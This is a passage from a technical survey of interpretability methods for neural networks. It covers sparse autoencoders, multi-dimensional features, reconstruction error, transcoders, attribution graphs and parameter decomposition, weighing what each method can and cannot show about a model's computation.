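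Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on an artificial tree of 20 features, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the relations among siblings by giving them opposing directions. Matching pursuit recovered the relations both between levels and among siblings, as long as the features within a level did not overlap too much. The test particularly suits matching pursuit because the tree has perpendicular directions at different levels, and each step of the method leaves a remainder perpendicular to the latent just chosen. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse on features without such a hierarchy.

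On four vision models, matching pursuit explained more variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. Each additional step lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, so one trained dictionary can give a coarse or detailed description, depending on when the researcher stops. The order of the latents reflects how much of the remainder each one explains, so it is another ranking by size rather than importance to the model.

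Costa and colleagues showed how much the choice of tool can affect a model's apparent organization. They studied CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space. Ordinary SAEs trained on its activations found mostly latents that responded only to images or only to text, while matching pursuit found many that responded to both. Since the model was the same, the encoder must have influenced at least one of these results. Costa and colleagues favor the shared latents, but they did not test whether CLIP uses them or compare the levels in their dictionaries with levels in the vision models' own computation.

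### Local and global dictionaries

Vision models also offer a scale that does not depend on dictionary size. A vision transformer keeps a vector for each patch of an image and another for the image as a whole. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one SAE on the patches and another on the whole-image vectors. They then learn a sparse matrix C that predicts the image-level latents from the patch-level ones:

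z_G ≈ ReLU(C z̄_L + b),

where z̄_L combines the patch latents over the whole image. The entries of C cannot be negative, so each one measures how much a local latent, such as one for wings, contributes to the prediction of a global latent, such as one for birds. Training then alternates between adjusting the patch SAE to improve this prediction and adjusting C.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested these links on images in which people had labeled 11 kinds of objects and their parts. They found the latent that best matched each object and each part, then checked whether C connected the right pairs. The links had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for links based on how often the latents occurred together. The score was 0.75 with a different rule for limiting the number of active latents, so the recovered hierarchy depended considerably on that rule.

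This check against human labels shows that the method can recover the fact that birds have wings. But a model could recognize birds by their outlines and still have activations from which one can predict "bird" when wings are present. Training the patch SAE to fit C may also strengthen links that the model does not use. Benou and Riklin Raviv edit local latents to change the predicted class, but the edits pass through C and a separate classifier trained on the global latents, not through the vision model's remaining layers. The edits therefore test the explanation's own pathway from parts to objects.

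### When two methods agree

If a Matryoshka SAE and a matching pursuit SAE found the same hierarchy, the hierarchy could still come from assumptions the methods share rather than from the model. Both describe activations as sums of a few directions from a dictionary, and both learn the directions by minimizing reconstruction error. Agreement would count against some other explanations. For instance, the hierarchy could not come just from the sizes chosen for the Matryoshka levels, because matching pursuit has no such levels. Costa and colleagues also adapted their artificial tree from the Matryoshka paper, so success on it is not independent evidence for the two methods.

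Both methods would normally also use the same activations, which reflect the data. For example, if the text mentions labradors in contexts typical of dogs, the activations may preserve enough of this pattern for both methods to find it, even if no later layer treats dog breeds alike.

Suppose each method reports a parent–child link 90% of the time when the model uses it, and 30% of the time when it exists only in the data. One positive report then triples the odds that the model uses the link. Two positive reports multiply the odds by nine if the methods err independently, but the second adds nothing if the methods always agree. Nobody has measured where real SAEs fall between these extremes, but their shared assumptions and data suggest that their errors are far from independent.

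The experiment on "short" provides a different kind of evidence because it changed the model's activations and measured the effect on its spelling. A similar test of a hierarchy would remove the direction shared by the children and check whether the model loses the information common to all of them but still distinguishes them.

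## What sparse dictionaries leave out

A sparse dictionary can hide part of a model's computation in two ways. A list of directions doesn't show that several of them form one larger object, such as a circle or a curve. The reconstruction error, which researchers usually set aside, may also contain features or computations the model depends on.

### Covering a circle with directions

Suppose a model represents the hour of the day as a point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. A dictionary has n evenly spaced directions in the plane of the circle, and one latent is active at a time. The error is largest for points halfway between two neighboring directions. These points are at an angle of π/n from each direction, so the best multiple of either one misses them by sin(π/n). This error is 0.26 for 12 directions, 0.09 for 36 and 0.01 for about 314. The error keeps shrinking as the dictionary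 grows, but the researcher still sees only a list of latents for particular times, which doesn't show that the latents form a circle or that the one for 11 p.m. is next to the one for midnight.

The plane has two dimensions, so four latents, one for each direction along each axis, could reproduce the circle exactly if two could be active at once. But the usual sparsity penalty is lower for one latent that points straight at an activation than for two that add up to it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that if the penalty is not too strong, adding any new direction in the plane lowers the average loss over the circle, even though the original latents already span the plane.

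Their other proof does not depend on the penalty. Suppose a feature varies in d dimensions, its activations have length t, and the SAE may use at most k latents for it at a time, with k smaller than d. To keep every error below ε, the dictionary needs at least

C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents, where C does not depend on ε. For the circle, d is 2 and k is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 if one latent may be active and by 4 if two may be. Once k reaches d, the growth stops, and d directions are enough if their strengths can be negative. Feature splitting is therefore unavoidable when an SAE has to reconstruct a feature closely with fewer active latents than the feature has dimensions. The proof assumes that the feature's values fill a continuous patch in all d dimensions. A feature with only seven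 possible values never needs more than seven latents.

### Rings and curves in language models

The standard example of a multi-dimensional feature is the day of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counts a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no change of axes splits it into two independent features or two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently, and so would dog breeds if each breed had its own direction.

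Such features can be found by grouping SAE latents that point in similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. This method found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. The dictionaries already contained the latents that form these circles, but the circles were visible only when those latents were grouped.

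They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has a circle for days but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would, so a model can evidently have a circle without using it for this arithmetic.

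Drawing a circle through the points for the seven days also assumes that the positions between them mean something. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifted the activation toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the ring behaved more like seven separate states. As the activation was moved around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, much as it does at the boundaries of stable regions. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours,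 while a step of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found that behavior changes smoothly along the ring, but they altered the activation close to the output, where few layers remained to turn a position into a definite day. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not always indicate a separate state, and that weekdays may be a special case because the concept has only seven values. If they are right about weekdays, seven latents match the model's level of detail, and a continuous ring would exceed it. The dictionary would still omit the order of the days, but it would not be missing any values between them.

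Other features look more continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and surfaces, which researchers call manifolds, for quantities such as age, temperature and color in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own patch.
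- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents are active, and no small group accounts for the shape.

In artificial data with 48 known shapes, SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution as the number of active latents increased. On Llama, all five SAE designs showed dilution on average. Reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. Among the latents that responded to calendar years, some fired on every tenth year and others followed the decade.

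Researchers can sometimes recover the shape by grouping latents afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model with latents in place of spins, so couplings are positive between latents that fire together and negative between those that exclude one another. The couplings separated latents for colors, days and temperature, but grouping by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not. The method is unreliable when latents respond to several shapes at once.

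### The geometry that an encoder assumes

An SAE can also miss features because of how its encoder divides activation space. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a cluster of activations only if such a boundary separates it from the others. A TopK encoder, which keeps the k strongest latents, can separate clusters by angle. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

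Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested SAEs on data that violate these assumptions. In two dimensions, ReLU latents identified one cluster perfectly, but their F1 score never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

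Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned points. It identified both two-dimensional clusters perfectly, though it also tended to divide a cluster into smaller ones. SpaDE also makes an assumption about the data, namely that distance separates concepts. They doubt that any single design suits all data. A feature's absence from one SAE's dictionary is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

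### Dictionaries of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) uses groups of directions as its units instead of single directions. It keeps the groups that respond most strongly and applies no sparsity penalty within a group, though a separate penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions in each group. Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA on GPT-2 with three kinds of ordinary SAE. Every dictionary had 24,576 directions, with a target of 120 active at once. SASA arranged its directions in groups of six.

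| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| full absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| absorption in families such as weekdays and colors | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| accuracy in telling members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| accuracy of verbal descriptions of the units | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |

In Mistral 7B, a single group contained the whole ring of months. Removing the subspace of the group that best detected month names cut the model's probability of producing a month name from 86% to 41%, so the model uses something in that subspace.

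A group can also be too broad. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions of its six dimensions. The researcher chooses the maximum group size, which is another explicit cutoff. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's objective recovers a feature's subspace, but only for one feature in isolation.

### How much the error matters to the model

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, found that replacing GPT-2's residual stream activations with SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as moving them the same distance in a random direction. SAEs are known to make activations too short, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. These results suggested that SAEs might be systematically missing something important.

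Gurnee also suggested a less worrying explanation, that random directions are too weak a comparison. If a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the model uses only 500 of them, half of a random error's squared length lies in dimensions that don't affect the output. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the original result and then replaced the random directions with more realistic ones, each the difference between two activations unrelated to the one they were changing. Steps in these directions changed the output about as much as SAE errors did, although the match varied by layer.

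SAE errors do about as much damage as an ordinary change of the same size in the model's activations, which is more than one would expect if the errors lay mostly in directions the model ignores.

### Loss recovered and compute recovered

Researchers often report the damage as "loss recovered". A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the common formula

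(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero.

Almost any tool looks good against this baseline, because setting the residual stream to zero at some layer deletes everything the model has computed up to that point. Suppose the original loss is 2 and zero ablation raises it to 11, slightly worse than the 10.8 from guessing at random among 50,000 tokens. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 then scores 98%. A substitute that ignored the preceding text and predicted tokens only from how common they are might have a loss of 7, and it would still score 44%.

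The score also makes large differences between tools look small. SASA scored 98.7% and the best ordinary SAE scored 99.7%, but SASA increased the loss about four times as much (1.3% of the range against 0.3%). Gurnee also objects that the loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token. A reconstruction could rearrange the probabilities of all the other tokens and still score 100%.

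In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) propose measuring an SAE by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted. If that loss is 2.2, and a model trained with a tenth of the original's compute also has a loss of 2.2, the SAE recovers 10% of the pretraining compute. They reported 10% for their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, although its loss recovered was 98.2%. The two scores differ so much because reducing a large model's loss even slightly takes a lot more compute.

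Features may contribute very unequally to the loss, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the SAE found 10% of GPT-4's features. Calculating the figure requires knowing how loss falls with compute for comparable models, which outside researchers often don't know. The figure is also for an SAE inserted at a single layer, and using SAEs at several layers could lose more performance.

Even a perfect reconstruction score would not show that the latents are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a single direction exactly when two or more latents can be active at once. For example, two latents on opposite sides of the direction, each 80 degrees from it, add up to an activation of length 1 if each has a strength of 2.88. Removing one of them leaves an error nearly three times as long as the activation. An experimenter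 who ablated that latent could easily conclude that the model depends on it.

### Noise or missed computation

Under Greenspan and colleagues' criterion, it would be correct to leave out an SAE's error if the error consisted only of detail finer than the model has learned. The GPT-4 result is strong evidence that the error contains more than that, because discarding it worsens the model's performance so much, though part of the error could still be noise.

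Gao and colleagues raised the possibility of unstructured noise because their SAEs' error seemed to approach a floor above zero as the dictionary grew. Their fitted formula for GPT-4 implies a floor of about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. The floor can't be a strict limit, though, because an infinitely large dictionary could give each activation its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly.

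Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error is predictable. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error. On new activations, the map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Missing features would produce a linear part like this, because a feature's contribution can be found by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction. The linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, which fits this explanation.

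*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides further evidence that SAEs miss features. SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of that error. General SAEs therefore seem to leave out some ordinary features that a more specialized dictionary can learn.

The nonlinear part of the SAE error is harder to explain than the linear part. In middle layers, its share of the activations' variance stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, and a more powerful encoder barely reduced it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable latents.

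Curved features could be one source of the nonlinear error. In the circle example with 12 directions, the best linear map predicts only about 2% of the squared error, so nearly all of it would count as nonlinear. But using 36 directions instead of 12 cuts the squared error by 89%, whereas the nonlinear error in middle layers did not shrink as dictionaries grew. Circles therefore can't explain that error unless larger dictionaries devote few of their extra latents to circles. The SAE's own mistakes are another possible source. When a latent fires although its feature is absent, the resulting error comes from the SAE rather than the model's computation.

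Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested whether the model uses each part by adding the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. This is good evidence that the model uses both, at least in that layer.

Some of the missing structure may be too dense for a sparse description. Gurnee points out that GPT-2's representation of a token's position in the text has about 20 dimensions, so describing it accurately would take 20 active latents on every token. That is half the number that an SAE with an L0 of 40 activates on an average token.

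Predictability alone cannot distinguish noise from missed computation, because a model may represent something without using it. A more direct test would keep the SAE's reconstruction but replace its error with the error from an unrelated input. If the chosen observable stayed within the error budget, even on rare inputs, it would not depend on anything specific to the original error. If the observable changed, the researcher could restore parts of the original error to find which ones mattered. However, a change would be weaker evidence than no change, because combining a reconstruction with an unrelated error could produce an activation unlike any the model normally encounters.

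## Transcoders that match the output by a different mechanism

A transcoder replaces a layer's weights with new ones, whereas methods that decompose the weights directly keep the originals. Transcoders can still be informative. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used them to study circuits in GPT-2, and in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) they recovered the known MLP parts of a network more accurately than SAEs did. But these results do not guarantee that a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the layer it replaces. Olah writes that he and others underestimated this problem when they switched from SAEs to transcoders.

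### A memorized data point

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU neurons per input:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same neurons, with one latent for each.

Olah then made one data point, p, unusually common. Its first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed an extra latent that detected p and produced the output for it, although the layer itself has no such unit. The latents for positive values of the first three inputs stopped firing on p.

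The sparsity penalty, which in Olah's experiments roughly counted the active latents, encourages the transcoder to memorize p. The layer's own method needs three active latents for p, while memorization needs one. If p makes up 5% of the data, memorizing it reduces the average number of active latents per example by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. This lowers the average penalty by 0.1λ if each active latent adds λ. The reduction is proportional to both the frequency of p and the strength of the penalty, which fits Olah's experiments, where the product of the two determined whether memorization appeared.

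Memorization also makes the ordinary latents less accurate on other inputs, because they have to stay off when the input is p. For example, the latent for x₁ could compute ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃). The expression inside the ReLU equals −0.2 on p, so the latent stays off. The latent is still correct when x₁ is the only nonzero input, but it wrongly fires at 0.3 when x₂ is −0.5 and the other inputs are zero. Memorization lowers the training loss only if the reduction in the sparsity penalty outweighs such errors.

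Suppose the memorizing latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. The transcoder then matches the layer exactly on p. But if x₁ drops to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, while the transcoder's are all 0.9.

### Matching Jacobians

This difference is visible in the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. At p, each of the layer's first three outputs responds only to its own input, so the 3×3 block of the Jacobian for these inputs and outputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the transcoder, each of these outputs responds to all three inputs, so the same block contains only ones.

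For any ReLU layer, the Jacobian is

J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the active neurons, and eᵢ and dᵢ are the input and output weights of neuron i. Olah considers this a natural standard form for comparing weights. Reordering the neurons leaves J unchanged, as does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights.

He therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians. In the example above, six entries differ by 1, so the sum is 6. Calculating the full matrices for a language model would take a lot of compute, because an MLP with 2,560 inputs and 2,560 outputs has a Jacobian with about 6.6 million entries for every token.

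Random vectors give the same result on average at a much lower cost. Let A be the difference between the Jacobians, and let v be a random vector whose entries are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The average of vvᵀ is then the identity matrix, so the average of ‖Av‖² is

E[vᵀAᵀAv] = trace(AᵀA),

which is the sum of the squared entries of A. Computing Av only requires finding how the outputs change when the input moves in the direction v. In the example, the nonzero entries of Av are v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃ and v₁ + v₂, apart from their signs. Each has an average square of 2, for a total of 6.

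Adding this penalty removed the memorizing latent, although the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah stresses that the work is preliminary and does not claim that Jacobian matching is the ideal solution. Training could find ways to match the Jacobian without learning the right latents. For example, a latent that computes ReLU(100x − 99.99) is only 0.01 at x = 1, so it adds almost nothing to an ordinary L1 penalty, but its slope there is 100. A penalty closer to a count of active latents would penalize such a latent more.

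Because of superposition, Olah would not aim for a perfect match between a transcoder's Jacobian and that of the original layer. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features, he expects it to produce one large singular value in the layer's Jacobian and nine small ones. He regards the small ones as side effects that a transcoder should not copy. Researchers would have to check whether this holds for each layer, since the smallest singular values of a transformer's weight matrices can matter to its predictions.

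In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders matched the Jacobian of the original layer in an 18-layer language model less closely than smaller ones did. Sparsity also limits how well any transcoder can match the Jacobian, because each active latent contributes a matrix of rank one. A transcoder with 50 active latents can therefore respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions. They also tried units that each apply a small matrix to the input. These matched the Jacobian better at the same L0, but it was harder to interpret what they did.

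### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers those transcoders replace. Many of the latents were close copies of single neurons, even though researchers had adopted transcoders partly because neurons are polysemantic.

The models in the study use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is σ(g)u. Here g and u are the dot products of the input with two weight vectors, w_g and w_u. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is about gu and its gradient is

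u w_g + g w_u.

If g and u are about equally large, the gradient points along w_u + w_g when u is positive and along w_u − w_g when u is negative. Each neuron therefore has two input directions, one for each sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a copy if its encoder matched one of these directions and its decoder matched the same neuron's output weights. For the following figures, both cosine similarities had to exceed 0.7:

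| Model | Copies in the dictionary, later half of layers | Copies among active latents, earlier half | Copies among active latents, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 34% |

In seven of the 13 transcoders, copies of neurons made up more than half of the active latents in the later half of the layers. Their share of the dictionary was much smaller, because each copy fired more than ten times as often as other latents on average. These shares depend considerably on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, copies accounted for 83% of activations in a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B. Copies were also more selective than the neurons they copied. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical copy fired about a third as often as its neuron.

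Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on that layer that differed only in their random starting weights. In transcoders with about 262,000 latents, roughly 89% of the copies had a close match in the other transcoder, compared with 3% of the remaining latents. Even with a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred in the other transcoder. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting each sign separately.

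This pattern held for the transcoders above, which kept a fixed number of latents active, but not for every kind. In JumpReLU transcoders, where each latent has its own learned threshold, about 67,000 latents recurred but only 13,000 were copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the other recurring latents, so it would be premature to dismiss every latent that isn't a copy.

The training method also explains part of the instability. In the transcoders with a fixed number of active latents, many latents that weren't copies had barely moved from their random starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead, training reached the same loss faster, and the share of latents whose encoder resembled a neuron's input direction (cosine above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. Very different dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well,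 so the loss does little to distinguish between them.

Comparing Jacobians tests more directly whether the transcoder matches the layer's computation. In the same layer, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's was about 0.3. The copies alone also scored about 0.3, while the other latents scored about 0.05. Keeping only some of the layer's own neurons, as many as the transcoder had active latents, gave a higher similarity than the full transcoder, by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers. A latent that faithfully represented a feature spread over several neurons should score well even though the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, because the latent would combine their contributions. The other latents' low score is therefore good evidence that most of them do not follow the layer's response to small changes.

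An experiment on addition tested larger changes. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting those neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that wrote to the same part of activation space. Removing the contributions of all 87 cut accuracy to 31%. Removing only the 63 that most resembled the neurons cut it to 75%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

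Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. Their figures leave some doubt, because removing the 24 together with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. The two groups may carry overlapping information, in which case either could partly make up for the loss of the other.

### Better reconstruction without better predictions

On Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons with a trained linear map had higher reconstruction error than transcoders but lower KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same advantage in KL divergence in the other models they tested. When they added further trained terms to the pruned neurons, such as a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, the reconstruction improved but the KL divergence did not. Some of the structure that a transcoder learns to reduce its reconstruction error may therefore make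 little difference to the model's predictions.

However, KL divergence is averaged over all tokens, so it can miss rare features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether single transcoder latents and single neurons could detect 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they took the latent or neuron that detected it best and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents and almost none for neurons. Classifiers that used eight neurons detected the pairs almost perfectly, so the neurons do carry the information jointly.

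Some of these word pairs may occur only about three times per million tokens. If losing one raised the KL divergence by 1 every time it appeared, the average would rise by only 0.000003. The low KL divergence of the pruned neurons therefore does not show that the model does not use word pairs.

A common word pair also resembles Olah's repeated data point, because a transcoder can use fewer active latents by giving the pair its own latent. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder scored 22% and an ordinary one scored 3%, so the score depends heavily on the training objective. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original models represent these pairs as separate features.

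In one case, a transcoder seems to clarify what several neurons do together. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". One transcoder latent was active only for "red". Its output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a combination of four neurons, compared with 0.58 for the closest single neuron. This is only one example, but it suggests that some latents that do not copy a neuron still describe real structure in the layer.

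### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with these transcoders, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

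Researchers correct the substitute model separately for each prompt by keeping the attention patterns fixed and adding each reconstruction error back as a constant. For example, if one coordinate of an MLP's output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, they add 0.8. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the correction forces this match, so it isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. If a change to an earlier layer lowers the true output to 3 and the transcoder's prediction to 3.6, the corrected model still adds 0.8 and returns 4.4 instead of 3.

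In the graph, the strength of a connection is the earlier latent's activity multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The transcoder's errors appear as separate nodes with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because the transcoder does not account for how they arise. These nodes show where the explanation has gaps. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled capitalization, almost all of the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

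Researchers check whether the original model uses the mechanisms in a graph by perturbing the model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. But suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

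They also ran broader checks on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. They then made the same perturbations in the corrected model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

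Some of these checks are easy to pass. If a graph shows that latent A directly excites latent B, suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B, because with attention held fixed the experiment largely repeats the calculation behind the connection. A more informative test is whether suppressing A also reduces a latent C that depends on B. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed several latents at once in their case studies and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push latents to negative values to change the output. The results support the general outline of a graph better than its individual connections.

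The results on copied neurons also suggest that the late layers of these graphs deserve more trust than the early ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs with nine transcoders. In nearly all of the transcoders, copies made up about 40% or more of the latents in late layers, but they made up at most a third in early layers. Early connections therefore depend more on latents with less evidence of a counterpart in the model.

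### Replacing one layer at a time

Olah defends transcoders by arguing that having to match the model's activations after every layer limits how far their method can diverge from the model's. This argument applies only to inputs on which the transcoders fit well.

Cross-layer transcoders weaken this defense because their latents can skip steps. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, demonstrated this with a hand-built network of two layers. It computes

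(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Four of its first-layer latents each recognized one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. In the original network, cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation. Transcoders trained for each layer separately recovered both steps.

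The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the length of a latent's concatenated output vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length one to each of two layers adds √2, or about 1.41, to the penalty, while two separate latents of the same strength would add a total of 2.

Indirect evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. Lange and colleagues also compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2 2B as it recited the MIT software license. At the word "sell", the cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorized the text. The graph from single-layer transcoders also included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs.

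Suppressing those latents changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The model therefore seems to use these directions for more than reciting the original license. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the true circuit, so the single-layer graph could also contain steps that the model does not use.

Ameisen and colleagues recognized this risk when they chose cross-layer transcoders, which shortened the paths from input to output to an average of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders. However, the single-layer transcoders predicted the direction of changes after a perturbation about as well as the cross-layer ones, though their errors grew slightly faster over several layers. Replacing one layer at a time prevents a transcoder from skipping layers but does not ensure that the resulting graph predicts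 how the model will respond to interventions.

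## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Unlike a transcoder, parameter decomposition keeps a network's original weights and splits them up. The weights of a network with a million parameters form a vector of a million numbers. Researchers look for several vectors of the same size, called parameter components, that add up to this vector. The sum of any selection of components is also a possible set of weights for the same architecture, so they can run the network with some components removed.

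Infinitely many sets of vectors sum to the network's weights, so these methods also require that each component be simple and that only a few components be necessary for any one input. Lee Sharkey explained in episode 41 of the AXRP podcast (2025) that without the simplicity requirement, a single vector containing all the weights would qualify.

### Early versions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, this method estimates how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network again with only the few components that contribute most and trains them to reproduce the original output. Each component has as many values as the network has weights, so a thousand components take up a thousand times as much memory as the network. The results also depend heavily on the training settings.

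*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation required by splitting each weight matrix into much smaller pieces. A second network learns to predict which pieces an input needs, replacing the earlier rule of keeping a fixed number of components. Training checks these predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces predicted to be unnecessary. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Riggs applied this method to a transformer trained on a toy task and to one layer of GPT-2.

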